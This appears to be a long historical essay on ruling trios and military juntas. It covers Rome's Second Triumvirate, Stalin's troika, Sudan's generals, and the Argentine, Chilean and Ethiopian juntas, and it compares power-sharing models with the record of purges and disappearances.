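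Antony, Octavian and Lepidus met on a river island near modern Modena. According to Appian's *Civil Wars*, Antony and Octavian each drew up five legions on opposite sides, and Lepidus searched the island before waving his cloak to call them over. After two days the three had agreed to hold supreme power for five years and had divided the western provinces. An assembly surrounded by their troops passed the law giving them this power on 27 November.

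On the island, Lepidus agreed to keep three legions and give up seven, so that Antony and Octavian could lead twenty each against Brutus and Cassius. But if legions measured power, Lepidus could still keep the three men together with only three, because whichever of the other two was slightly weaker would need him there to avoid being left alone with the stronger.

Antony, Octavian and Lepidus also revived proscription, which the dictator Sulla had introduced in 82 BC. They published lists of people whom anyone could kill for a reward and whose property the state seized. According to Plutarch's *Life of Antony*, they divided the empire easily but quarrelled over the names, because each wanted to kill his enemies and save his relatives. Plutarch says they settled the quarrel by trading victims. Octavian gave up Cicero, the orator who had supported him against Antony. Antony gave up his uncle,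 Lucius Caesar, and Lepidus gave up his brother Paullus.

The fullest explanation of the bargaining is in Cassius Dio's *Roman History* (Loeb translation, 1917). Romans had changed sides so often during the civil wars that a friend of one triumvir was often an enemy of another. A triumvir who wanted to kill a colleague's friend had to give up one of his own, and sometimes several for a prominent victim. Political scientists call such an exchange of support logrolling. The triumvirs traded away their right to object, which could have protected people on whom they disagreed, so a person was in danger as soon as one triumvir wanted the death more than another wanted to prevent it.

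Ancient writers disagree on how many people the triumvirs proscribed. In Appian's account, the triumvirs first sent killers after twelve or seventeen people, then published a list of 130 names and another of 150. He says they eventually condemned about 300 senators and 2,000 knights, the wealthy class below the senators, to death or confiscation. The historian François Hinard reviewed the evidence in 1985 and estimated that about 300 people were proscribed in all. Some escaped, including Lucius Caesar and Paullus. Cicero was killed, and Antony displayed Cicero's head and right hand on the speakers' platform in the Forum. The triumvirs wanted revenge, but they also needed money for their armies and condemned some people for their wealth.

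It is less clear that three rulers killed more people than one would have done. Dio thought they did, because more people were making the lists, and added that Octavian did nothing of the kind once he ruled alone. But Sulla's lists had about 520 names, more than Appian's successive lists for the triumvirs. By the time Octavian ruled alone, most of his opponents were dead or reconciled, and Dio wrote more than two centuries later, under emperors who still used Octavian's title of Augustus. There is better evidence that bargaining also endangered the triumvirs' own friends, whereas Dio notes that Sulla had spared his.

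The alliance continued after Antony and Octavian defeated Brutus and Cassius, the enemies it had been formed to fight, at Philippi in 42 BC. The two men then took most of the provinces for themselves and left Lepidus with Africa. Their soldiers pressed them to settle a quarrel in 40 BC, and Antony married Octavian's sister. In 36 BC Lepidus helped Octavian defeat Pompey's son Sextus, who had held Sicily and sheltered fugitives from the proscriptions. Lepidus ended that campaign with about twenty-two legions and claimed Sicily. Octavian went into Lepidus's camp and won over the soldiers, and Lepidus spent the rest of his life in forced retirement.

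That left Octavian and Antony with no serious rivals in the Roman world except each other. They broke openly in 32 BC, Octavian won the naval battle of Actium the next year, and Antony killed himself in 30 BC. The pair's collapse fits the model, but Lepidus's fall does not if power is defined as a fixed number of legions, because he was at his strongest on paper in the weeks before his men deserted him.

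### Stalin, Zinoviev and Kamenev

In Moscow, as Lenin's health failed in 1922 and 1923, Zinoviev, Kamenev and Stalin began working together in the Politburo as a trio, or troika, to stop Leon Trotsky from succeeding him. Trotsky had organised the Red Army and still headed the war ministry. Zinoviev ran the party in Petrograd, soon renamed Leningrad, and led the Communist International, the organisation of foreign Communist parties. Kamenev headed the Moscow city government and chaired the Politburo in Lenin's absence. Stalin, General Secretary since April 1922, controlled party appointments.

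A party conference condemned Trotsky's supporters in January 1924, days before Lenin died. That May the Central Committee heard a letter in which Lenin had advised the party to remove Stalin as General Secretary. Zinoviev and Kamenev argued for keeping him. Trotsky gave up the war ministry in January 1925, and by the end of the year the trio of Stalin, Zinoviev and Kamenev had broken up.

The quarrel was partly about Trotsky. Zinoviev and Kamenev had wanted to punish him more harshly, and Stalin had refused. Stalin told the party congress of December 1925 that if they cut off one leader today, they would cut off another tomorrow and a third the day after. His argument follows the same reasoning as the model, though he later expelled all three men from the party. They also disagreed about concessions to the peasants and about Stalin's view that the Soviet Union could build socialism without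 revolutions elsewhere. Stalin's new ally, Nikolai Bukharin, defended the concessions. When Kamenev told the congress that Stalin could not unite the leadership, only the Leningrad delegates gave him much support. Kamenev's side lost by 559 votes to 65.

The four-person example suggests that if Kamenev, Zinoviev and Trotsky had powers of 3, 4 and 5 and Stalin had 10, the three should have removed Stalin. Zinoviev and Kamenev did join forces with Trotsky in 1926, but by then Stalin's supporters controlled the party bodies that would decide the contest. The party had expelled all three by the end of 1927. Zinoviev and Kamenev were among the first victims of Stalin's show trials, in 1936, and a Soviet agent murdered Trotsky in 1940.

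These numbers are invented, and in 1923 it was far from obvious that Stalin should be given the 10. Trotsky led the army and was more famous, so his colleagues may have looked ahead correctly but misjudged who was strongest. Stalin's power also grew during the contest, because defeated opponents left vacancies and he had the most influence over who filled them. In the model, an expelled member's power disappears.

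### Burhan and Hemedti

Sudan's two generals never merged their forces. Abdel Fattah al-Burhan commanded the regular army. Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, commanded the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), which grew out of militias that the dictator Omar al-Bashir had used in the western region of Darfur. Bashir had kept the RSF separate partly as protection against an army coup, and Hemedti also had income from gold. In April 2019, after months of protests, the two forces joined in overthrowing Bashir. Their commanders then shared power with civilians until October 2021, when they arrested the prime minister and took over.

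The civilians had no troops, so removing them did not upset the military balance, but it left two armed commanders with no third party between them. In December 2022, under pressure from protesters and foreign governments, the generals signed an outline agreement to return to civilian rule, which required the RSF to join the army. The army wanted this done in about two years and the RSF wanted ten. A quick merger would have ended Hemedti's independent power, while a slow one would have given him time to increase it. War broke out in Khartoum on 15 April 2023.

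Such a pair is unstable, as the model predicts, but in the model the stronger member expels the weaker one without suffering any losses. Neither general could do that. In August 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations reported in *Civil War in Sudan* that the army had retaken Khartoum, while the RSF controlled much of Darfur and was besieging El-Obeid, a city on the route to the capital.

Nobody has a reliable count of deaths for the whole war. Researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine estimated more than 61,000 deaths from all causes in Khartoum State during the first fourteen months, about 26,000 of them violent. *Sudan Civilian Toll Nears 10,000, Group Says* (Diarra, 2026) reports that a UN-linked protection group counted about 9,749 civilian deaths from January to October 2026, more than half of them in the Kordofan region. In late 2025 the International Organization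 for Migration reported more than nine million displaced people inside Sudan, and over four million others had fled abroad. El Fasher, a Darfur city now under RSF control, once had more than a million people. Humanitarian groups now count fewer than 70,000 there, according to *Fewer Than 70,000 Remain in El Fasher, Sudan* (Diarra, 2026).

### Why trios break up

The simplest cause of a trio's collapse is a member's death. If the three have powers of 3, 4 and 5 and any one of them dies, the remaining two are unequal and the stronger can expel the weaker. A trio therefore needs all three members to survive, or a way to replace them that the others accept, and Rome's trio had no replacement for Crassus.

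The loss of a common enemy has a less certain effect. Under the model, three balanced rulers should stay together after defeating an outsider, because each still needs the other two. The Roman trio of 43 BC lasted six years after Philippi, although it still faced Sextus Pompey for most of that time. The troika broke up within a year of Trotsky's resignation. The difference may lie in who gained from each victory, since Stalin's control of appointments gave him a growing advantage over both partners.

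Shifting power is the hardest problem, because the fear that holds a trio together also stops its members from acting against one who is growing stronger. Suppose the members have power 3, 4 and 5, and the two weaker ones see that the strongest will soon reach 8, more than their combined power. They could still expel him now, but the member with power 4 would then expel the member with power 3. The weakest member loses either way and has little reason to help. Power can shift through conquest, as it did for Caesar, through appointments, as it did for Stalin, or through a new technology such as advanced AI. Rulers could agree in advance to prevent such shifts, but nobody could enforce the agreement.

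Four famous cases cannot show how often small groups fail, because civil wars and purges attract more attention than uneventful power-sharing. In their survey *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) cite newer research suggesting that many autocracies rest on a balance between factions that cannot defeat one another. They also warn against treating a simple game between a few players as a description of a real dictatorship. Real factions have lieutenants and soldiers who can change sides, as Lepidus's did.

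## Argentina's junta, 1976–1983: shared power, rivalry and mass disappearance

On 24 March 1976 Argentina's armed forces overthrew President Isabel Perón, whose government had lost control of the economy and political violence. The three service commanders formed a junta: General Jorge Videla of the army, Admiral Emilio Massera of the navy and Brigadier Orlando Agosti of the air force. They called their regime the Process of National Reorganisation. It lasted until December 1983, and no one man ever controlled it. Its forces abducted and secretly killed thousands of people.

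### Offices in thirds

On the day of the coup, the Junta Militar (1976) signed four copies of its founding act, one for the presidency and one for each service's headquarters. The act dissolved Congress, removed the Supreme Court's judges and left the commanders to choose a president. Under the rules that followed, the junta ranked above the president and could dismiss him. Commanders and presidents were to serve three-year terms. A commission of nine officers, three from each service, examined draft laws in place of Congress.

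The services divided the rest of the state in the same way, under what officers called the 33 per cent rule. In the first cabinet, each service held two ministries, and civilians held economy and education. The services also shared out provincial governorships and television channels. In Buenos Aires, the army took Channel 9, the air force Channel 11 and the navy Channel 13.

The officers wanted to avoid a repeat of the presidency of General Juan Carlos Onganía, whom a coup had installed in 1966. He kept the service commanders out of government, and they had to stage another coup in 1970 to remove him. A president who answered to the junta could not shut them out again. Equal shares of power also committed all three services to the regime, so that none could later blame the others for it.

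Equal shares favored the smaller services, because the army had more men than the navy and air force combined. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, a member that strong would expel the other two. But the model treats each member as a single actor, and Argentina's generals disagreed among themselves. They also remembered 1962 and 1963, when rival military factions fought each other with tanks and aircraft.

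### Rivalry in government

The junta departed from its own design at the start by making Videla president while he still commanded the army, so he sat on the body that was supposed to supervise him. Massera wanted the president to be a "fourth man" outside the junta, which would also have made Massera, an admiral, the equal of any general. The argument lasted two years. In August 1978 Videla handed command of the army to General Roberto Viola and stayed on as president, no longer commanding any troops directly.

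Massera also hoped to become a popular civilian leader like Juan Perón, Isabel's late husband. His officers made some prisoners at the Navy Mechanics School (ESMA) in Buenos Aires write press summaries and political papers for this project. He left the junta in September 1978, when his term as commander ended, and later founded a party, but it never won a following.

Each service could obstruct a policy that hurt it. The economy minister, José Alfredo Martínez de Hoz, wanted to cut the state's deficit and sell its companies. Officers who ran those companies resisted, all three services bought expensive weapons, and commanders who feared unrest would not accept high unemployment. He opened the economy to imports and foreign loans but could not control spending. Average annual inflation stayed at around 100 per cent or more throughout his five years in office.

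Viola became president in March 1981, during a banking crisis. He reversed some of Videla's economic policies and talked to the political parties, which alarmed harder-line officers. The junta removed him that December and replaced him with General Leopoldo Galtieri, the army commander, who kept both posts, as Videla had at first. Galtieri's fellow generals forced him out in June 1982, after Argentina lost the Falklands War. The threat of removal was therefore real, but officers used it against one president who had moved towards the civilians and another who had been defeated, and never to stop the killings.

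### How the disappearances worked

In October 1975 Isabel Perón's government ordered the armed forces to fight left-wing guerrillas throughout the country. A defence directive gave the army the main responsibility. The army divided Argentina into zones, most under an army corps commander, and split these into subzones and areas. The navy worked from its own bases. The army later delegated three districts west of Buenos Aires to the air force.

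After the coup the commanders kept this structure but changed the method. *De la participación* (1985), a chapter of the judgment against the commanders reproduced by the human rights group Equipo Nizkor, sets out the stages. Intelligence officers identified a suspect. An armed group that hid its identity then seized the suspect, usually at night, after having the police stay out of the area. The group took the captive, blindfolded, to a secret centre in a military building or one under military control. Interrogators there tortured captives for more names, which led to further abductions. Meanwhile, officials told relatives and judges that they knew nothing. Lower-ranking officers had wide freedom to release captives, hand them over to the courts or to official detention, or kill them.

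The bodies of many people killed by the junta's forces were never found. Crews from the navy and other forces drugged prisoners and threw them from aircraft into the sea or the River Plate, as Adolfo Scilingo, a former naval officer, confessed in 1995.

After Argentina returned to democracy, President Raúl Alfonsín created a truth commission, CONADEP, which identified about 340 secret detention centres. The military had lawful alternatives, including courts martial for civilians, but CONADEP's *Recommendations of the National Commission* notes that these led to only about 356 convictions.

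Nobody has found a central register of the victims. Viola told the court that he received daily reports as army commander, but that no organisation collected information from all three services on clashes, deaths and the identity of corpses. Massera said the same, and said this was because the services had no joint command. Both men were on trial and had reason to play down what they knew. Army intelligence evidently kept a tally, since in July 1978 a Chilean agent in Buenos Aires reported its figure of 22,000 dead and disappeared since 1975. In 1983 the last military president, General Reynaldo Bignone, ordered records on detainees destroyed.

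This secrecy is one reason the number of victims is still disputed. CONADEP's 1984 report listed 8,960 people who were still missing (8,961 in other accounts), while human rights groups estimate 30,000. The commission's list includes only named cases reported to it within a few months of its creation. It leaves out people whose bodies had been identified and those whose families were afraid to come forward. According to the United States Institute of Peace's *Truth Commission*, the commission allowed for this fear by putting the real total between 10,000 and 30,000. No list of names supports the figure of 30,000, and later official lists have stayed below 10,000. The commission's count is therefore best treated as a minimum, and 30,000 as an estimate that nobody can verify.

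### The Trial of the Juntas

In December 1983 Alfonsín ordered the prosecution of nine former commanders. A military court delayed, so a civilian court, the Cámara Nacional de Apelaciones en lo Criminal y Correccional Federal, took over the case (*Causa N° 13/84*) and gave judgment on 9 December 1985.

The prosecutor argued that each junta was responsible as a body, so its members should answer for crimes by all three services. The judges found instead that each commander had kept exclusive control of his own service and had taken orders from nobody, and they held him responsible only for what his own subordinates had done. They treated him as a principal, not merely an accomplice, because he controlled the organisation that carried out the crimes, in which any subordinate who refused an order would be replaced by another.

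Equipo Nizkor's *Graduación e individualización de la pena* (1985), the chapter on sentencing, gives these totals, apart from robberies:

| Commander | Service | Murders | Cases of torture | Unlawful detentions | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videla | Army | 66 | 97, four of them fatal | 306 | Life |
| Massera | Navy | 3 | 12 | 69 | Life |
| Agosti | Air force | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 years 6 months |
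| Viola | Army | 0 | 11 | 86 | 17 years |
| Armando Lambruschini | Navy | 0 | 10 | 35 | 8 years |

These totals cover only the sample of cases that the prosecutor brought. The division by service greatly affected the outcome. The judges acquitted Massera of 83 further murders, including all 66 for which they convicted Videla. Agosti's zero for unlawful detention omits eleven people held at Mansión Seré, the air force's secret detention centre. The judges found him responsible for detaining them, but too much time had passed to punish him for it.

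The judges acquitted Galtieri, Admiral Jorge Anaya and the air force commanders Omar Graffigna and Basilio Lami Dozo. They found no proof that the army had committed such crimes after Galtieri took command in late 1979. That finding came into doubt in 2002, when a judge ordered his arrest over the disappearance of guerrillas in 1980.

Dividing responsibility by service was lenient to the commanders, but it also opened the way to cases against the officers below them, as a commentator pointed out in El Diario del Juicio (1986), a newspaper devoted to the trial. The judges asked for investigations of the zone and subzone commanders. Under pressure from the army, Congress soon passed laws that stopped most such prosecutions until the 2000s. President Carlos Menem pardoned the convicted commanders in December 1990 (International Crimes Database).

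### Did sharing power make the violence worse?

Sharing power seems to have spread the violence across more organisations. Each service had its own intelligence staff, armed groups and prisons, and could abduct people without the others' permission, so the mutual vetoes that slowed economic reform did not apply. A family searching for a relative had to deal with several commands, any of which could deny holding the person. Pilar Calveiro, one of the eleven at Mansión Seré, was abducted in May 1977. In June the air force transferred her to the navy's ESMA, where she was held until October 1978, except for two months elsewhere.

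The rivalry may also have added victims. Kidnappers murdered Elena Holmberg, one of the regime's own diplomats, in December 1978. She had worked at the embassy in Paris, where the navy ran a propaganda office, and her relatives and colleagues suspected Massera's men. Such victims were few compared with the thousands killed because officers considered them subversive.

It is harder to show that sharing power increased the total number of crimes. According to the court, the army committed the most crimes and did so across the country, while the navy's were confined to some of its bases and the air force's to its three districts. The army did most of the killing under a single commander, who had given his generals great freedom to run their zones. A dictator leading the same army could have done the same. The commanders could still enforce their orders, since abductions stopped once they ordered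 an end to them.

A comparison with Chile, where General Augusto Pinochet came to dominate his junta, does not settle whether shared power made Argentina's repression deadlier. Pinochet's regime killed or disappeared about 3,200 people in a country with well under half of Argentina's population. Per capita, that toll is close to CONADEP's count for Argentina but little more than a quarter of the human rights groups' estimate.

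There is no good evidence that sharing power restrained the killing. Any of the three commanders could have objected in the junta to what the others were doing. At the trial they claimed that the junta had never discussed the campaign, though Agosti admitted that it had discussed such matters as an invitation to human rights inspectors. Junta minutes that the air force found in 2013 show that the commanders weighed the effects of the inspectors' visit and prepared a statement on the disappeared. They dealt with the political damage jointly but left the abductions to each service. Rome's triumvirs had bargained over individual names, but the commanders did not need to, because none of them intervened to save the others' victims.

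### Close to war with Chile, 1978

In 1977 an international tribunal awarded Chile three small islands near the mouth of the Beagle Channel, at the southern tip of South America. Argentina's officers feared that the islands would give Chile a claim to Atlantic waters, and in January 1978 the government declared the award void. Talks failed, and both countries moved troops to the border.

On 12 December 1978 the foreign ministers of Argentina and Chile met in Buenos Aires and agreed to ask the Pope to mediate. Videla approved, but the junta overruled him within hours, and the Argentine minister had to tell his Chilean counterpart that the agreement was off. Videla no longer commanded troops or had a vote in the junta, so his approval did not bind it. Several corps commanders were openly demanding war, and a commander who supported compromise risked looking weak in front of his own officers.

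The armed forces planned to seize the disputed Beagle Channel islands around 21 December 1978, and the fleet put to sea, but a storm delayed the landing. Pope John Paul II then offered to send an envoy, and the junta accepted. In January 1979 both governments formally asked him to mediate, and in 1984 the two countries signed a treaty that left the islands with Chile. The arrangement meant to keep the president weak had nearly caused a war he was trying to avoid. But the commanders who had blocked his earlier attempt at mediation accepted the pope's offer, so they were not set on fighting.

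### The Falklands, 1982

Before Galtieri became president, he and Anaya, the new navy commander, shared the aim of recovering the Falkland Islands, which Britain held and Argentina claimed as the Malvinas. Lami Dozo later had officers find out how long the two had been discussing it and, according to a writer in La Nación, concluded that the talks went back to April 1981. Anaya is widely believed to have made the plan a condition of supporting Galtieri for president. On 5 January 1982 all three commanders agreed to consider military action if diplomacy failed.

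The best account of what followed comes from the regime's own inquiry. *El Informe Rattenbach* (Tessey, 2025) explains that Bignone ordered it in December 1982 to establish who was responsible for the conduct of the war. Lieutenant General Benjamín Rattenbach led the commission, which had the usual division among the services, with two retired officers from each. Its report was so harsh that Bignone, the last dictator, ordered it kept secret for 50 years, according to *Argentina declassifies scathing review of blunders committed during Malvinas war* (MercoPress, 2012).

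A general, an admiral and a brigadier prepared the invasion in secret, which cut them off from most of the cabinet and from diplomats who might have questioned the plan. The commanders assumed that Britain would negotiate once Argentina held the islands, and that the United States would stay neutral. The planners were working towards mid-May at the earliest, but in March a party of Argentine scrap-metal workers landed on South Georgia, another British island, and Britain sent a ship to remove them. According to minutes in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Rattenbach Enquiry files*, the Military Committee, where the commanders directed military strategy, decided at naval headquarters to bring the planning forward. On 26 March the junta ordered the invasion, and troops landed on 2 April.

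Because Argentina invaded early, it fought before the southern winter set in and before most of the anti-ship missiles it had ordered from France arrived. Nobody in the junta had both the information and the motive to insist on waiting. Galtieri needed a success to revive an unpopular government, Anaya had wanted the operation from the start, and Lami Dozo, who had joined the junta only in December, did not stop them. The Soviet decision to invade Afghanistan was similarly made by a few men who had already agreed among themselves.

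The commission found that the services had largely fought separate wars. The air force's southern command did not answer to the admiral in charge of the theatre, and the commanders did not set up a joint operations centre on the mainland until late May. After a British submarine sank the cruiser *General Belgrano* on 2 May, the navy kept its surface fleet close to the coast. Air force pilots had to attack British ships, although the services had always left war at sea to the navy. La Nación's *La otra cara del Informe Rattenbach* quotes the commission's finding that the pilots lacked specific training and had to try out new methods in combat. The commission judged Lami Dozo's leadership less severely than that of the other two commanders. It also praised a marine battalion for its willingness to work with other services, which suggests that such cooperation was unusual.

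Argentina surrendered on 14 June, after about 650 Argentines and 255 British servicemen had died. Rattenbach's commission held the three commanders jointly responsible for going to war, whereas the judges of 1985 refused to hold commanders jointly responsible for the disappearances. The findings are compatible because the commanders ordered the invasion together but ordered the killings separately, each within his own service. When Galtieri fell, the navy and air force left the junta in protest at the army's choice of Bignone as president. They rejoined in September 1982, in time to negotiate the end of military rule.

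## Chile and Ethiopia: two juntas in which one officer came to dominate

Soldiers seized power as a group in Chile in 1973 and in Ethiopia in 1974. Unlike in Argentina, one officer came to dominate each junta within a few years. Chile's General Augusto Pinochet never abolished the junta, and in 1988 its members refused to help him stay on after he lost a national vote. Ethiopia's Mengistu Haile Mariam had his chief rivals on the ruling committee shot in 1977. He held power until 1991, when he fled as rebels closed in on the capital.

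### Pinochet takes the presidency

Chile's armed forces overthrew Salvador Allende, the elected socialist president, on 11 September 1973. The junta's four members were General Augusto Pinochet of the army, Admiral José Toribio Merino of the navy, General Gustavo Leigh of the air force and General César Mendoza of the Carabineros, the national police. Pinochet had commanded the army for less than three weeks and had joined the plot late, but he led the oldest and largest service and became head of the junta.

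The National Commission on Truth and Reconciliation, which investigated the regime's killings after the return to democracy, described how power had moved to Pinochet. For about three weeks the commanders openly discussed taking turns as the junta's president, then dropped the idea. A decree of June 1974 gave executive power to the junta's president alone, and another in December gave Pinochet the traditional title of President of the Republic. The junta kept the power to make laws and amend the constitution, but all four members had to agree.

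This unanimity rule let each of the other three members block Pinochet's bills, but it also kept them from passing laws he opposed. Outside lawmaking he had few restraints. He ran the ministries and still commanded the army. Before the coup, senior promotions had needed the Senate's consent. After the junta closed Congress, an officer's career depended entirely on his superiors and, in the army, ultimately on Pinochet.

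Pinochet also gained control of the secret police, the National Intelligence Directorate (DINA). It grew out of a group of army majors and colonels who began working together at the Military Academy around the time of the coup. The decree that formally created DINA in June 1974 placed it under the junta, but in practice it answered to Pinochet. Its officers hunted down the far left and wrecked the careers of soldiers they considered "soft". The commission concluded that by the end of 1974 only Pinochet could have stopped DINA, and the junta showed no interest in trying.

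In September 1976 DINA agents in Washington killed Orlando Letelier, a former minister under Allende, and his colleague Ronni Moffitt with a car bomb. The murders brought heavy pressure from the United States. In August 1977 Pinochet replaced DINA with a new agency, the CNI, which kept many of DINA's key men.

Economic policy depended on Pinochet's favour too. Before the coup, a group of free-market economists had prepared a plan in contact with the navy. They met resistance inside the regime until Pinochet adopted the plan and imposed it on those who objected. Argentina's economy minister never had such backing. With Pinochet's support, the Chilean programme survived even the crash of 1982, when output fell by about 14 per cent.

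### The removal of Leigh

Leigh was Pinochet's most persistent opponent in the junta. He disliked the economists' programme and wanted a timetable for restoring democracy. In January 1978 Pinochet held a referendum asking Chileans to endorse him against United Nations criticism of the country's human rights record. Leigh and Merino objected. The Comptroller General, whose office checked the legality of decrees, ruled against the vote and was soon persuaded to resign.

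On 18 July 1978 the Italian newspaper *Corriere della Sera* published an interview with Leigh. In Makinde's (2019) summary, he warned that nobody could indefinitely deny Chileans their tradition of freedom and democracy. He also said that he would reconsider his place in the junta if investigators confirmed that the state had murdered Letelier. Six days later Pinochet, Merino and Mendoza dismissed him under a clause that let the remaining members decide whether a colleague had become unable to serve. Army units stood ready near air force bases. Most of the air force's generals also left, either because the junta had passed them over or in protest. Fernando Matthei, an air force general who was minister of health, took command of the air force and joined the junta the same day (El Cronista, 1978).

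Pinochet could therefore remove a commander, but only with Merino's and Mendoza's agreement. He could not abolish the air force's seat or give it to an army officer. Matthei owed his promotion to Leigh's removal, but he inherited Leigh's veto over laws and his independent command of the air force.

### Barros's case that the junta still bound Pinochet

Robert Barros argues in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* (2002) that Pinochet did not become a personal dictator, although most scholars took his rise as evidence that he had. Barros himself held the usual view when he began his research. Then a retired officer lent him transcripts of the junta's meetings from 1973 to 1990. The transcripts, along with more than 300 volumes of papers on individual laws, revealed disagreements that the regime had kept secret.

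Political theorists since Jean Bodin and Thomas Hobbes have argued that an absolute ruler cannot bind himself, because he can repeal any rule he makes. Barros thinks this holds for a single ruler but not for a group that can act only by unanimous consent. Once the four commanders in Chile's junta had agreed on a rule, none of them could change it alone. They had wanted rules because the services were historically separate and no commander could give orders to another's men.

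Barros does not claim that these rules protected ordinary Chileans. When the commanders agreed, nothing in law could stop them. In 1974, for example, people affected by the junta's decrees asked the Supreme Court to rule them unconstitutional. The junta responded by declaring that any existing decree that conflicted with the constitution had amended it.

The junta accepted tighter limits with the constitution of 1980. Pinochet had tried to hold both executive and legislative power himself, and the navy and air force commanders had resisted. In Barros's account, the constitution was a compromise that ended this dispute by keeping the junta as the legislature. Pinochet gave up his seat on the junta when the constitution took effect in March 1981, although he chose the general who replaced him. The junta could no longer amend the constitution on its own, and a new Constitutional Court could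 strike down its laws.

The court's most important ruling concerned Pinochet's future. Under the constitution, the commanders would name one candidate for the next eight-year presidential term, and voters would accept or reject him in a plebiscite. The junta's bill would have let the vote go ahead without the independent tribunal meant to supervise elections. In September 1985 the court ruled, four to three, that the tribunal had to be working by the time of the plebiscite. The 1980 plebiscite that approved the constitution had been held without electoral registers because officials had burned them after the coup. For the 1988 plebiscite, Chile had new registers, and the opposition could watch the count.

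Pinochet may have accepted the constitution because he expected to win under it. The commission suggested that he may have thought he would stay in power for sixteen more years.

### The plebiscite of 1988

The commanders named Pinochet as their candidate, though some would have preferred a civilian. On 5 October 1988 nearly 55 per cent of voters rejected him. Declassified American documents published by the National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington, describe his plans to use violence to annul the vote. Officials in his regime told American agents about the plans and then refused to carry them out.

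A report by the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) describes a meeting of the junta that night. Pinochet spoke of using extraordinary powers to have the armed forces seize the capital. Matthei refused, and when Pinochet asked again, Matthei replied that Pinochet had had his chance as the official candidate and had lost. Rodolfo Stange, who now led the Carabineros, and Humberto Gordon also refused. Gordon's refusal is the most surprising, because he represented the army and Pinochet had appointed him. The DIA noted that several versions of the meeting reached the press, so the details are less certain than the outcome.

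Pinochet was apparently willing to override the result of the vote, but he needed his colleagues' support and they withheld it, so the court and the constitution did not stop him by themselves. But without the court's 1985 ruling, there might have been no credible count, and the commanders would have had no clear defeat to hold him to. The commanders also knew that a coup against the voters would meet strong opposition in Chile and abroad, so it is hard to say how much the rules mattered to them.

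Genaro Arriagada, who first developed the opposite view in the 1980s, stressed Pinochet's manipulation of the army's rules on promotion and retirement. Blattman and colleagues compare six statistical measures and report broad agreement that Pinochet's Chile was personalist, with small differences over the dates. Some of these measures record how many posts the ruler holds and how closely he controls the security forces. Pinochet was president and army commander, and the secret police answered to him, so he scores high on these, and his score would hardly change if a naval commander quietly held up a bill.

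Barros counts as a limit anything that stopped Pinochet from making or changing the law alone. Scholars who call the regime personalist ask who controlled appointments and the police, and whether anyone could remove him. Both sides can be right about the part of the state they describe. Pinochet ran the executive almost unchecked, and the commission described political rule as "rigidly centralized" around him. But he lost the presidency because he could not rewrite the rules of succession alone. He fits Gill's description of a predominant leader better than that of a dominant one, at least in the 1980s. Before then, only Leigh had tested the power of Pinochet's colleagues as seriously, and he lost.

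### When Chile's regime killed

The yearly figures do not show the killing in Chile increasing as Pinochet pulled ahead of the other commanders. It should have increased if sharing power restrained the country's rulers. In *A 50 años del Golpe de Estado en Chile* (2023), Fuentes Alburquenque counted 3,216 people whom the regime killed or made disappear, using records from Chile's Museum of Memory and Human Rights.

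| Period | Killed or disappeared | Who held power |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September to December 1973 | 1,832 | The four commanders jointly |
| 1974 | 421 | Pinochet took executive power in June |
| 1975–1977 | 371 | Pinochet as president, with DINA under him until August 1977 |
| 1978–1979 | 40 | Pinochet, who removed Leigh with the others' support in July 1978 |
| 1980–1990 | 552 | Pinochet, under the new constitution from March 1981 |

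More than half of the victims, 1,668 people, were killed or disappeared before the end of October 1973. In *Deaths and Disappearances in the Pinochet Regime*, Freire, Meadowcroft and colleagues (2019) coded the truth commission's cases individually and found a similar concentration, with 633 in September and 504 in October.

The killing was therefore worst when power was most evenly shared, but this does not show that sharing power caused it. The weeks after a coup are dangerous under any leadership, because the new rulers fear resistance and the old government's supporters are easy to find. Some of the early killing was also carried out under Pinochet's personal authority. In the "Caravan of Death" of September and October 1973, a general acting as Pinochet's delegate led a military delegation through the provinces, and dozens of people were secretly executed along the way.

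Later changes in the death toll had other causes. By 1978 DINA had destroyed most of the underground left, and its crimes abroad had become a liability. Killings rose again to a peak of 93 in 1983, when an economic crisis set off mass protests. But concentrating power did make the killing harder to stop, because after 1974 only Pinochet could decide to restrain DINA.

DINA's share looks larger if one counts only disappearances. The United States Institute of Peace, summarising the truth commission, dates most forced disappearances to between 1974 and August 1977. But a list in Green Left's *Detained-disappeared in Chile* (1998) dates 632 of 1,198 disappearances to 1973 and 535 to the next four years. The disagreement may come from definitions, since soldiers in 1973 often shot prisoners and hid the bodies, whereas DINA later made disappearance a planned method.

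The other services also took part in repression while DINA operated. The truth commission's report, as reproduced by Archivo Chile, describes a "Joint Command" that carried out political repression, mainly in Santiago, from late 1975 to late 1976. Air force men dominated it, and their service made people disappear even though its commander, Leigh, wanted to return to democracy.

### Ethiopia: from a committee of soldiers to Mengistu

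In early 1974, strikes, mutinies over pay and anger at a famine that officials had concealed weakened Emperor Haile Selassie's government. At the end of June, units of the army, police and territorial army sent delegates to a committee in Addis Ababa, which became known as the Derg ("committee"). It had roughly 120 members, from privates to majors. The soldiers excluded higher ranks because they thought senior officers were too close to the emperor. Mengistu, a major sent by the Third Division from the eastern city of Harar, soon became one of the Derg's leaders.

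The Derg deposed the emperor on 12 September 1974 and made Aman Andom, a popular general from outside its membership, its chairman. Aman wanted to negotiate with the separatists fighting in Eritrea, in the north, and opposed executing the ministers and generals whom the Derg had imprisoned. On 23 November troops surrounded his house, and he died in the fighting. That night a firing squad shot nearly sixty prisoners, including two former prime ministers and a grandson of the emperor. The Derg's members had voted to execute them without trial.

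The committee voted to carry out its first mass killing more than two years before Mengistu ruled alone. He had pushed for the executions, but many other members also voted for them. They may have been more willing because no single member would bear the blame. After the vote, none of them could easily reconcile with the old regime.

Another outsider, General Teferi Banti, became chairman, with Mengistu and Atnafu Abate as his deputies. The Derg had already used force against dissenting soldiers in October 1974, when its troops stormed the camp of army engineers who were demanding civilian government. In July 1976 it executed one of its leading members, Major Sisay Habte, for an alleged plot.

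Mengistu's colleagues tried to restrain him. At the end of December 1976 two captains, Alemayehu Haile and Mogus Wolde Mikael, led a reorganisation that divided the Derg into a congress of all its members, a central committee and a smaller standing committee. The changes strengthened Teferi's position as chairman and made Mengistu head of the council of ministers, with less power over the Derg itself. On paper, this was a sensible way to stop the move towards personal rule.

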